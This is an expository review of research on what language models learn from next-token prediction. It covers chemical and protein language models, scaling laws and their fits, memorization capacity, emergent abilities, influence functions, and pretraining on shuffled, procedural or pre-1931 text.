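Larger models might learn more chemistry from the same strings. In *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 million to 1 billion parameters, mostly on next-token prediction. They measured the loss in bits per molecule because notations differ in how many tokens they need. Each token is easier to predict in SELFIES, an alternative to SMILES, but a molecule takes about 155 tokens, compared with 47 in SMILES, and the total loss is higher.

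On new molecules from the same database, the loss fell from 71.5 bits per molecule for the smallest model to 45.0 for the largest. Each one-bit drop in loss doubles the probability of the correct string, so the largest model assigned a typical molecule about 95 million times as much probability as the smallest did.

Chemical properties also became easier to predict from the models' representations. The R² of linear probes rose from 0.74 to 0.94 for general properties such as molecular weight, and from 0.68 to 0.82 for estimates of how tightly a molecule binds to certain proteins. The models learned to separate valid strings from corrupted ones very early in training, but they needed several times as much text to learn the chemical properties.

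Balaji and colleagues then used the models to design molecules. A model proposes molecules, a program scores them for a goal such as binding to a chosen protein, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring proposals more likely. The program could score at most 10,000 molecules for each of 22 design tasks and 3,000 for each of five target proteins, which made good first guesses valuable. Beyond about 5 million parameters, there was almost no improvement:

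| | 5 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (bits per molecule) | 54.1 | 45.0 |
| Total score on 22 design tasks | 16.45 | 16.68 |
| Total binding score for five proteins (lower is better) | −65.8 | −66.2 |

Balaji and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the tests are too easy. A 32-million-parameter model already scored at least 0.9 on six of the 22 tasks, and a small model that proposes valid and varied molecules is a good enough starting point for reinforcement learning. But every model scored below 0.4 on two other tasks, which left plenty of room to improve. The second explanation is that chemical databases contain little information about function. Their makers chose molecules for variety and ease of synthesis, so a model trained on these databases mostly learns which molecules people can make.

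The larger models generalised better in one respect. On the molecules least like those in training, the smallest model's loss was 2.4 times its loss on ordinary molecules, compared with 1.3 times for the largest model. But the molecules the models generated stayed close to the training distribution. As the models grew from 5 million to 32 million parameters, the generated molecules became less like real ones by one standard measure, although the loss kept falling.

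Other work suggests that simple measures of success can mislead. In *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026), a model with only 1 million parameters learned to write mostly valid molecules after a short training run, so validity is a poor measure of what larger models add. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), Sieben and Zimmermann found a gap like the one Balaji and colleagues reported. Larger models and datasets lowered the pretraining loss but did little to improve predictions of molecular properties.

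### Hiding whole functional groups

If a model has to fill a gap that covers only the last oxygen in `C(=O)O`, the visible `C(=O)` already narrows the choice to a few atoms. If the gap covers the whole group, the model has to work out from the rest of the molecule what group could be there. In *Pre-trained Molecular Language Models with Random Functional Group Masking*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) pretrained models by masking whole functional groups. Their example is aspirin, `O=C(C)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`. Ordinary random masking may never hide its entire carboxylic acid group or its entire ester group.

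The fairest comparison is between RoBERTa models trained on the same number of molecules, with either whole functional groups or random stretches of the string hidden. Hiding whole groups gave better results on 7 of 12 tasks with 10 million molecules, 6 with 20 million and 10 with 100 million. The gains with 100 million molecules are fairly convincing, but there is no clear advantage with the two smaller training sets.

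Peng and colleagues highlight a larger gain on solubility, where the error fell from 0.491 to 0.343, but those figures come from models with different designs. When both models used RoBERTa and were trained on 10 million molecules, hiding whole functional groups raised the error to 0.571.

Ordinary masked-token training probably doesn't teach a model everything it could learn from the strings. A model can fill many gaps from the neighboring characters, much as the path-finding models could follow a path without using the goal. Hiding a whole functional group removes that shortcut. But part of the gain comes from chemists' knowledge rather than better prediction, because a program uses their definitions to choose what to hide.

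The effect was small in a related test on models that represent molecules as networks of atoms instead of strings. In *Multi-View Molecular Representation Learning with Hierarchical Graphs and Contextualized Fingerprints* (2026), masking at random instead of masking meaningful fragments lowered the average score on eight classification tasks by 0.91 points. *Self-Supervised Learning on Molecular Graphs* (2025) criticizes such studies for often lacking a formal account of why a given masking task should help predict properties.

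In *FARM*, Nguyen, Huang and colleagues (2024) supply even more chemistry by writing the functional group into each token. An oxygen in a ketone becomes `O_ketone`, and one in an alcohol becomes `O_hydroxyl`. They argue that plain SMILES has so few different tokens, most of them C, N and O, that models quickly learn to predict it without learning much about function. Their full system, which also uses a network of functional groups, came first on 11 of 13 standard tasks. This suggests that information about groups helps predict properties, but the model received that information as input, so it didn't have to discover it.

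### Proteins: evolution or physics

Protein sequences may teach a model more about function, because natural selection has removed many that don't work. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually written with 20 letters, that folds into a particular shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, related species that differ in one often have a compensating change in the other. Models trained to fill in hidden amino acids can predict which amino acids touch, and many researchers take this as a sign that they have learned these evolutionary patterns.

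In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, Batra and Keluskar (2026) consistently renamed the amino acids throughout a family of related proteins, for example by turning every L into a W. This doesn't change the statistics of which positions change together, and a classical method based only on those statistics made the same predictions as before. The 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, a protein language model, kept just 1.5% of its original top contact predictions after a random renaming of all 20 letters, but 65.5% when the researchers swapped letters only among chemically similar amino acids. Versions of ESM-2 with 8 million to 3 billion parameters all failed under random renaming.

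ESM-2 reads one sequence at a time, so it can't count changes across a family. But MSA Transformer, which reads the whole family, kept only 14.7%. So these models rely on which amino acids are present, not just on which positions change together. This doesn't show whether they have learned physics, because a model that understood charge and size would also fail after random renaming, when the letters stand for the wrong amino acids. Success with similar amino acids doesn't show this either, because evolution often swaps them for one another, and a model could learn the groups from those swaps. Newly designed proteins with no evolutionary relatives would be a better test.

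### Chemistry learned from ordinary prose

General-purpose language models learn chemistry from textbooks, papers and web pages, where SMILES strings often appear next to names and descriptions. How well they use this knowledge depends heavily on how the molecule is written. In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026), Phi-4 detected functional groups with an F1 of 0.35 from canonical SMILES and 0.67 from systematic chemical names, which often indicate the group, as in "ethanoic acid". The larger Qwen3-30B, with step-by-step reasoning turned off, scored 0.81 from canonical SMILES but 0.68 from rewritten SMILES. *MolecularIQ* (2026) also found that accuracy fell when the researchers rewrote the strings or renumbered their rings, and concluded that models often memorize patterns in the notation instead of reasoning about the molecule.

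Writing out a molecule's structure explicitly can help a great deal. With the notation introduced in *MoleCode unlocks structural intelligence in large language models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the correct molecular formula 80% of the time, compared with 3% from SMILES. The model could evidently count atoms but had trouble finding them in the SMILES string. Better notation may not be enough for harder questions. Gemini 3 Pro did best of the ten models tested on *ChemInsight* (2026), a broad chemistry benchmark, with 27.8% for scope and 10.7% for depth. Predicting measured properties can be harder still. When Karnysheva and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b extra chemical information and asked it to predict lipophilicity, its typical error was 2.53, compared with 1.01 for always guessing the average. All these general models had also gone through post-training, so their results don't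 show how much chemistry they learned from predicting text alone.

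## The role of parameter count and data size

Among models trained on SMILES strings, which represent molecules as text, larger models predicted the strings far better than smaller ones but were hardly any better at designing molecules. Models of ordinary text show a similar gap between loss and ability. Their loss falls so regularly with more parameters and data that engineers can estimate it before training. Specific abilities are harder to predict, and some stay absent across a wide range of model sizes before they appear.

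### A formula for the loss

For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, the loss on new text is roughly

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, an estimate of the entropy of the text. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little text. Researchers fit the five constants to the final losses of many training runs.

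Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of model size, data and computation, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. The depth and width of the network made little difference within a wide range. They recommended training very large models on a relatively modest amount of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with the same computing budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

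The constants they published were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published plot and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants made the errors worse. The original fit implied that a model like Chinchilla needs about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit agrees with the 20 that Chinchilla had. In the corrected fit, the irreducible loss $E$ is 1.8172 nats, the constants for parameters are $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $A = 482.01$, and those for text are $\beta = 0.3658$ and $B = 2085.43$.

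The table applies the formula with these constants to three models. The first two need about the same computation, which is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from too few parameters | Loss from too little text | Total loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
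| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 0.081 | 0.032 | 1.930 |

The 280-billion-parameter model has the highest loss because its shortage of text raises the loss more than its size lowers it. But even with unlimited text, a 70-billion-parameter model would still have a loss of 1.899. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a model capacity-limited when it has too few parameters for its data, and data-limited when it has too little data for its parameters.

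The bottom row resembles Llama 3 70B. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), that model was trained on over ten times as many tokens as Hoffmann and colleagues' rule suggests, and OLMo-7B on 17.5 times as many. Reaching the same loss this way takes more training computation than following the rule, but the resulting model is smaller and takes less computation to run.

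The formula is an empirical fit, and its constants depend on the text and how it is split into tokens. It is also hard to fit well. The standard procedure, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes it, runs the search from a grid of 4,500 starting points and keeps the best result. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines systematic errors in another popular fitting method, which can make extrapolations to larger models inaccurate.

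### What the parameters can store

A model can lower its loss on the training text by memorizing it, so it helps to know how much each parameter can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small GPT-style networks on random tokens. The tokens contain no patterns, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. With a vocabulary of 2,048, each token carries 11 bits of information, and a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704 bits.

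A network with 6.9 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 sequences. Adding sequences didn't raise the total. Across network sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the limit only from 3.5 to 3.8.

Real text has patterns, so Morris and colleagues had to separate memorization from general skill. They compared each network with a reference model trained on much more text. If a passage takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model but only 60 with the network's help, the network has memorized 40 bits about that passage.

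As the training text grew, this kind of memorization increased until the text exceeded the network's capacity, then declined. Loss on new text began to fall at about the same point. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network that can no longer store passages separately has to save space by sharing information between them, and that this produces general patterns. The timing supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. The explanation also fits the regression experiments on in-context learning, where transformers adopted a general method once the training set contained too many tasks.

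When trained on enough text, the networks completed passages from their training data correctly no more often than they completed new ones. A correct completion is therefore weak evidence that a model memorized the passage.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B could store about 0.18 terabytes, which is less than 4% of the size of its training text even after good compression. This is a long extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues measured capacity in networks with up to 20 million parameters. However, a formula based on their measurements predicted fairly well how easily training passages can be distinguished from new ones in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They had also carefully removed duplicates from their text, whereas web text repeats some passages many times.

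### Separate skills and a smooth average

If a model has room for only some of what the text could teach it, which parts does it learn? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that prediction depends on a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a given one or not. A smooth fall in loss then follows in four steps:

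1. The *k*-th most useful skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to $1/k^{\alpha+1}$, so a few skills help often and most help rarely.
2. Training acquires the most useful skills first. Each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens it helps with.
3. After *n* skills, the loss that further learning could remove is proportional to the combined share of all the remaining skills, which is roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$.
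4. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to *N*, and the removable loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

For example, if $\alpha$ is 1, doubling the number of skills halves the removable loss. The individual steps aren't smooth, but there are so many that their average looks smooth.

Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. In each subtask, the network had to tell whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Larger networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask dropped abruptly at some network size, while the average loss closely followed a power law.

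Language models fit the theory less clearly. In Pythia, a family of open models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues explain the gradual improvement by suggesting that most tokens depend on several skills. This makes the theory hard to refute, since it can accommodate both sudden and gradual improvement. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped tokens by which parameters the model would need to adjust to predict them better. In one group, the tokens continued numbered sequences. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, where the theory predicted 1.08, but the measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2.

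The theory also predicts that the exponent for data should be $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, because it takes a lot of text to supply enough examples of rare skills. With the corrected exponent for parameters, 0.35, the formula gives 0.26. The corrected exponent for data is 0.37, so at least one of the simplifying assumptions doesn't hold for those models.

Even without the theory, a small difference in average loss can be the sum of many separate gains. A skill that saves 2 nats on one token in 100,000 lowers the average loss by 0.00002 nats, so the difference of 0.018 nats between the top two models in the scaling table could come from about 900 such skills.

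### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test that included adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

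*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits, a model gives each correct digit the same probability $p$, and ten times as many parameters halve the loss on each digit. The model gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$.

| Parameters | Loss per digit (nats) | Chance of each digit | Chance of the whole answer |
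|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 2% |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 14% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 61% |

The loss falls steadily from row to row. But if a test has 20 questions and gives no credit for partly correct answers, the two smallest models will probably both score zero, and the ability will seem to appear at around a billion parameters. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues checked GPT-style models' sums digit by digit, larger models got steadily more digits right. The smaller models are still of little use to anyone who needs the complete sum.

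Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models that scored close to chance. They doubted it was the full explanation, because some of the jumps were on classification tasks, where small errors can't multiply over a long answer.

### Equal loss and equal ability

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models' abilities with their loss instead of their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese counterpart, and school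 mathematics problems in both languages), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats.

To check Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation, Du and colleagues measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option on the two exam tests. This probability changes smoothly, unlike a right-or-wrong score, but it also began to rise only once loss fell below 2.2 nats. The Brier score, which measures squared error in the probabilities (lower is better), improved earlier. But a model can improve its Brier score without knowing any answers. For example, it can lower its average score from 1.5 to 0.75 by giving each of four options 25% instead of picking one at random with full confidence. The models beat 0.75 only below the same loss threshold.

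So scoring explains some sudden abilities but not these. An unfamiliar question format doesn't explain them either, because scores rose steadily on a reading test with a similar format. Du and colleagues think the four tests are simply harder. Their 2.2 nats figure applies only to their text and tokens, so it can't be compared with the losses in the scaling table. Smaller studies have found similar thresholds. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), networks of different sizes had almost the same loss when they learned to resume an earlier sequence, though the smallest learned at a slightly higher loss.

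These results seem to conflict with the artificial-language experiments in which two transformers had almost the same loss but differed in how useful their representations were. Du and colleagues reply that those networks were close to the lowest possible loss, whereas large language models are still far from it. The artificial-language networks also had different training objectives, while Du and colleagues kept the text, tokens and architecture the same.

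Even if models with equal loss are equally able, it isn't always possible to predict what a model with lower loss will be able to do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study. On only 18 of them (39%) did scores follow a simple enough relationship with loss to support extrapolation. On the other 28, scores worsened as loss fell, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or jumped. Lower loss wasn't necessarily useless on those tests, since a jump is also an improvement.

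The text used to measure the loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models pretrained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, on questions about a passage. The RedPajama models did better when the comparison was made at the same loss on C4, but the C4 models did better when it was made at the same loss on computer code. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss and ability correspond closely when the pretraining text stays the same, even if the architecture and the tokens change. That would explain the reversal, but not the 39%, because most tests were irregular even when the text was the same.

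Small changes to a test can alter the trend too. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used a different number of answer choices and somewhat different models.

### The order in which skills appear

If loss doesn't show which skills a model has, tracking them directly may help. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using copies saved at different stages of pretraining. They used 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a skill as learned when a model first got more than 80% of the answers right.

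All the models learned skills in a similar order. Copying came first, then simple changes to words and letters, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, and finally harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, although some of the models had trained on very different text. The average fell to 0.53 when Liu and colleagues counted a skill as learned once a model reached half its own best score, rather than a fixed threshold. Under the relative definition, a model that never gets more than 10% right counts as having learned the skill at 5%, so the fixed threshold seems more meaningful.

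In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both. The 80% accuracy threshold makes this weaker evidence that models build complex skills from simple ones. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time. It would therefore pass the threshold on the components before the composite, even if combining the steps required no further learning.

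Another result suggests that combining skills takes some learning of its own. Liu and colleagues used the progress of tasks with similar internal representations to predict how accuracy on a composite task would develop during training. The predictions were fairly good, with an average R² of 0.68 to 0.84 depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points, so the progress of composite tasks has something in common that the progress of simple tasks doesn't capture.

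### More knowledge or different methods

In Michaud and colleagues' theory, a larger model learns more items from the same list. This is consistent with evidence that models of different sizes have similar abilities at the same loss and acquire skills in a similar order. Much of the difference scale makes may therefore be one of amount, with larger models learning more facts and rarer patterns and making fewer errors on each digit.

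But some methods are impossible for a model with too few layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, however its answers are scored. Ordinary one-layer transformers don't form induction heads, even with more training text. It is unclear how often this limit matters for large language models, which have dozens of layers.

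A failure at one size is also poor evidence that next-token prediction can't teach a skill. Given one example, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that left-to-right prediction might be the cause and suggested trying a model that also uses the words to the right. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, also a left-to-right model, later did better than chance with 540 billion parameters, after failing with 62 billion.

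A larger size also doesn't guarantee that a model learns the intended rule. The scaling formula describes average loss on text like the training text. That average is a weak guide to coverage and doesn't measure performance on inputs that the training distribution never produces. When Detkov and Thomson made their next-state models about 30 times larger, the models still failed on the transitions missing from training.

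*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers have seen sharp changes in smooth measures and in internal representations during single training runs, but don't yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a new internal mechanism. For example, a model might score better on five-digit sums because the same circuit makes fewer errors or because a new circuit carries digits correctly. To tell which, researchers would have to compare the circuits in models just before and just after the improvement.

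## Tracing abilities to the training text and changing that text

Comparing a model's circuits before and after it improves can show how its method changed, but not what in the training text caused the change. To find the cause, researchers trace a model's answers back to particular documents, or train a model on different text and check which abilities it still acquires.

### Scoring documents by their influence

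The direct way to measure what a document contributed is to remove it, train the model again and compare the two models. That would take a full training run for every document. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model instead. The influence of a document $x$ on an answer is

$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)$$

Here $L(x,\theta)$ is the loss on the document, and $f$ is the log-probability the model gives the answer. The gradient of $L$ shows which way training on the document pushes the parameters, and the gradient of $f$ shows how that push changes the answer's probability. The Hessian, $H$, measures how sharply the loss on the whole training text rises as the parameters move.

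Suppose a model has a single parameter and the document's gradient is −0.2, so training on the document pushes the parameter up. If the answer's log-probability rises by 0.5 per unit increase in the parameter and the curvature is 4, the influence is 0.5 × 0.2 / 4 = 0.025. If the rest of the text held the parameter in place more firmly, with a curvature of 40, the influence would be 0.0025.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million passages from the pretraining text, about 2.5 billion tokens, against 80 questions per model. Half the questions were about facts, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. The others required the model to calculate two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope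 of a line through two points, or the solution of a linear equation.

| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential passages | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning answers found in the 500 most influential passages | 2 | 0 |
| Slope questions with the method shown in the 100 most influential passages | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found the answer to at least one step, but the passages containing these answers had little influence. The influential passages for slope questions included a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line and a worked exam problem, neither of which contained the answer to the question asked.

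A passage that influenced one slope question also tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues found no such correlation for most pairs of factual questions. The correlation also mostly disappeared for control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, though some of the correlation in the original questions seemed to come from how the steps were formatted. These results are good evidence that the models learned a method from many documents that demonstrate it. But passages that influenced one kind of mathematics did not generally influence another, so the method is narrow and the results don't point to a general reasoning skill.

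In the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated for reasoning than for facts, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning draws on many documents and a fact on a few. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorize it, but they allow that the difference could be noise.

### Why a high score is not an experiment

An influence score predicts what would happen if a document counted for slightly more or less in training, but nobody removed the slope documents and retrained Command R to check. The prediction is also approximate, because Ruis and colleagues simplified the Hessian, held the attention layers fixed, and ignored the fine-tuning that had taught the models to follow instructions. They scored only a sample of the pretraining text, so the models could in principle depend on rare documents outside it, though Ruis and colleagues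 think this is unlikely for sums with such small numbers.

In their one real intervention, on a smaller set of data, they removed documents from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model according to their influence and retrained the model. Accuracy on reasoning and reading tasks fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. So the influence scores do identify documents that matter, at least in fine-tuning.

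Redundant training text makes abilities harder to trace. If a thousand web pages explain the slope formula, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score. Removing all thousand could still destroy the model's ability to use the formula. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the whole group and retrain the model.

Other evidence seems less favourable to the idea that models learn procedures. According to Ruis and colleagues, several earlier studies, including work by Razeghi and colleagues on arithmetic, all found that models' reasoning depends on how often similar problems occur in the training text. A model that had fully mastered multiplication would do equally well with common and rare numbers.

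The two findings are compatible if a model learns the steps of a method from many documents but carries out some steps better than others. It could learn the method for multiplying two-digit numbers and still make more mistakes on products that rarely come up. The link between frequency and accuracy is also only a correlation, since common numbers tend to be small or round and may be easier for other reasons. Training two models on the same text, but with extra arithmetic problems involving 37 for one of them, would show whether frequency itself improves accuracy.

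### Shuffled sentences

Changing the training text avoids the approximations used in tracing abilities to it. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained masked-token models on sentences with shuffled words. After fine-tuning on ordinary sentences, these models kept much of the performance of models pretrained on normal word order on standard language-understanding benchmarks.

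This is possible because pretraining on shuffled text teaches a model which words occur together. If the sentence about the chef becomes "oven the put in ___ chef the the", the model can still predict that "cake" is more likely than "senator" to fill the blank. Fine-tuning can then supply some of the information about word order that the model needs.

The result is evidence about the benchmarks at least as much as about the models. If a model does well on a test after training on scrambled sentences, a high score on that test is poor evidence that pretraining taught it grammar. The same goes for the chemical models that gained much of their benefit from Wikipedia. A better test would use pairs such as "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog", where the words are the same and only their order shows who was bitten.

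### Pretraining without any language

Some researchers pretrain models on data that contains no language. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used next-token prediction to pretrain small transformers on sequences generated by simple programs. One program wrote nested brackets, such as `([{}])`. Another wrote a list of symbols and then the same list without repeats, so `12` followed `122`. A third applied Rule 110, a fixed rule for updating a row of zeros and ones. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a task such as addition, sorting, or finding a particular item in a long sequence.

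Different programs helped with different skills. Pretraining on nested brackets improved performance on the search task, perhaps because closing a bracket requires the model to look back for the one that opened it. But brackets that matched without being nested did not help, and Shinnick and colleagues have no explanation for the difference. On multiplication, pretraining on the right kind of generated sequence worked better than on web text.

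The researchers also copied only parts of a pretrained network into a new one before fine-tuning. The two main parts of a transformer layer are attention and a feedforward block, which processes each position separately. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| What the new network received | Finding an item | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from the repeat-removal model | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
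| Only its attention layers | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| Everything from the Rule 110 model | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Attention from the first, feedforward blocks from the second | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

The attention layers seem to have learned a reusable way of finding earlier items, while other parts of the network interfered. Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the parameters within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Most of the benefit for search and addition disappeared, so the parameters' sizes alone did not explain it. Part of the benefit remained for sorting and for modelling ordinary language.

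These networks were tiny, most with two layers, and results varied a great deal between runs. The researchers also found out which parts to copy by trying the alternatives, so their best results are somewhat better than anyone could expect without that search. Shinnick and colleagues do cite some evidence at a larger scale, from work by Hu and colleagues in which text from artificial languages helped train a billion-parameter model more per token than natural language did.

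So a model can learn some useful operations from prediction without any text about the world. But *Nothing from Something* (2026) found that pretraining on language helped models based on GPT-2 learn new mathematical concepts faster, including zero. The paper doesn't settle whether the models carried over something from words like "nothing" or gained only general operations of the kind that brackets can teach. Pretraining the same network on brackets and then teaching it zero would help to answer this.

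### A model that stops in 1930

Training on shuffled or artificial text shows which abilities need little from language, but not how far a model can go beyond the ideas in ordinary writing. Testing that requires rich text that lacks a specific subject. Old text is suitable because, for example, nobody in 1930 wrote about the Python programming language.

In April 2026 Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters (*Introducing talkie*). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. That is 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as Chinchilla. They also trained a twin on modern web text, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation.

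On average the twin did better on standard tests, but many of those tests include questions about events after 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap on tests of knowledge. The two models did similarly on tests of basic language understanding and working with numbers, so most of what those tests measure doesn't depend on the modern web.

Errors in the scanned text probably explain some of the remaining gap. Every page had to go through optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a scanned page into characters, and many came out garbled. In one passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, Dorothy nears the "Emerald Cit4". In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on raw OCR text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

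Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs from a dated one only in its training cutoff. Talkie's twin comes closest, with the same architecture and amount of computation, but its text also differs in subject matter, style and legibility.

### Python for a reader of old newspapers

Levine and colleagues gave pairs of old-text and modern models HumanEval, a test that asks for short Python functions that fit a description. The prompt included a few other Python functions as examples, so the models had to learn the language from the prompt. A problem counted as solved if at least one of a model's 100 attempts was correct.

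The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training text contained code. The old-text models' scores rose slowly but steadily with more training computation. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and Talkie had to write the function that decodes it. Talkie reproduced the encoding function but changed the plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

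A correct program among 100 attempts might show that the model connected the description to the operation, but copying and chance could also explain it. Induction heads are good at copying from the prompt. If a model copied everything else reliably and gave the minus sign a probability of only 5%, it would produce the correct program at least once in 100 attempts 99.4% of the time. A better test would compare the probability of the minus sign when the description asks for decoding with its probability when the description asks for something unrelated. If the minus sign became much more likely only for decoding, that would be real evidence that the model had made this connection.

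A later experiment, *talkie-1930-coder*, by ricdomolm, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gave talkie much more help by fine-tuning it on 100,000 records of software agents at work. Talkie then solved an average of 4.48% of 446 real problems from software projects over five runs. The modern twin, after the same fine-tuning, averaged 5.75% over three runs. The difference is between five and six problems, and talkie's total varied from 16 to 23 between runs.

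Fine-tuning may account for nearly all of talkie's programming ability, so the comparison doesn't show that reading old newspapers prepares a model for programming almost as well as reading the web does. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that had no language pretraining but wrote coherent solutions to competition mathematics after heavy fine-tuning. Models in that paper failed outside the field they had trained on, whether mathematics or code. The comparison with talkie therefore lacks a third model that starts from random parameters and is fine-tuned on the same 100,000 records. We could credit the old text with some of talkie's ability only if that third model did clearly worse.

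### What failure at this size means

Talkie's weakness at Python from examples shows that a model of this size, trained on this text, doesn't learn to program just by gaining a general skill with language. Since the twin used equal computation, its much higher score must come from its text, and the code in that text is the obvious reason. Training another twin on web text without code would test this explanation.

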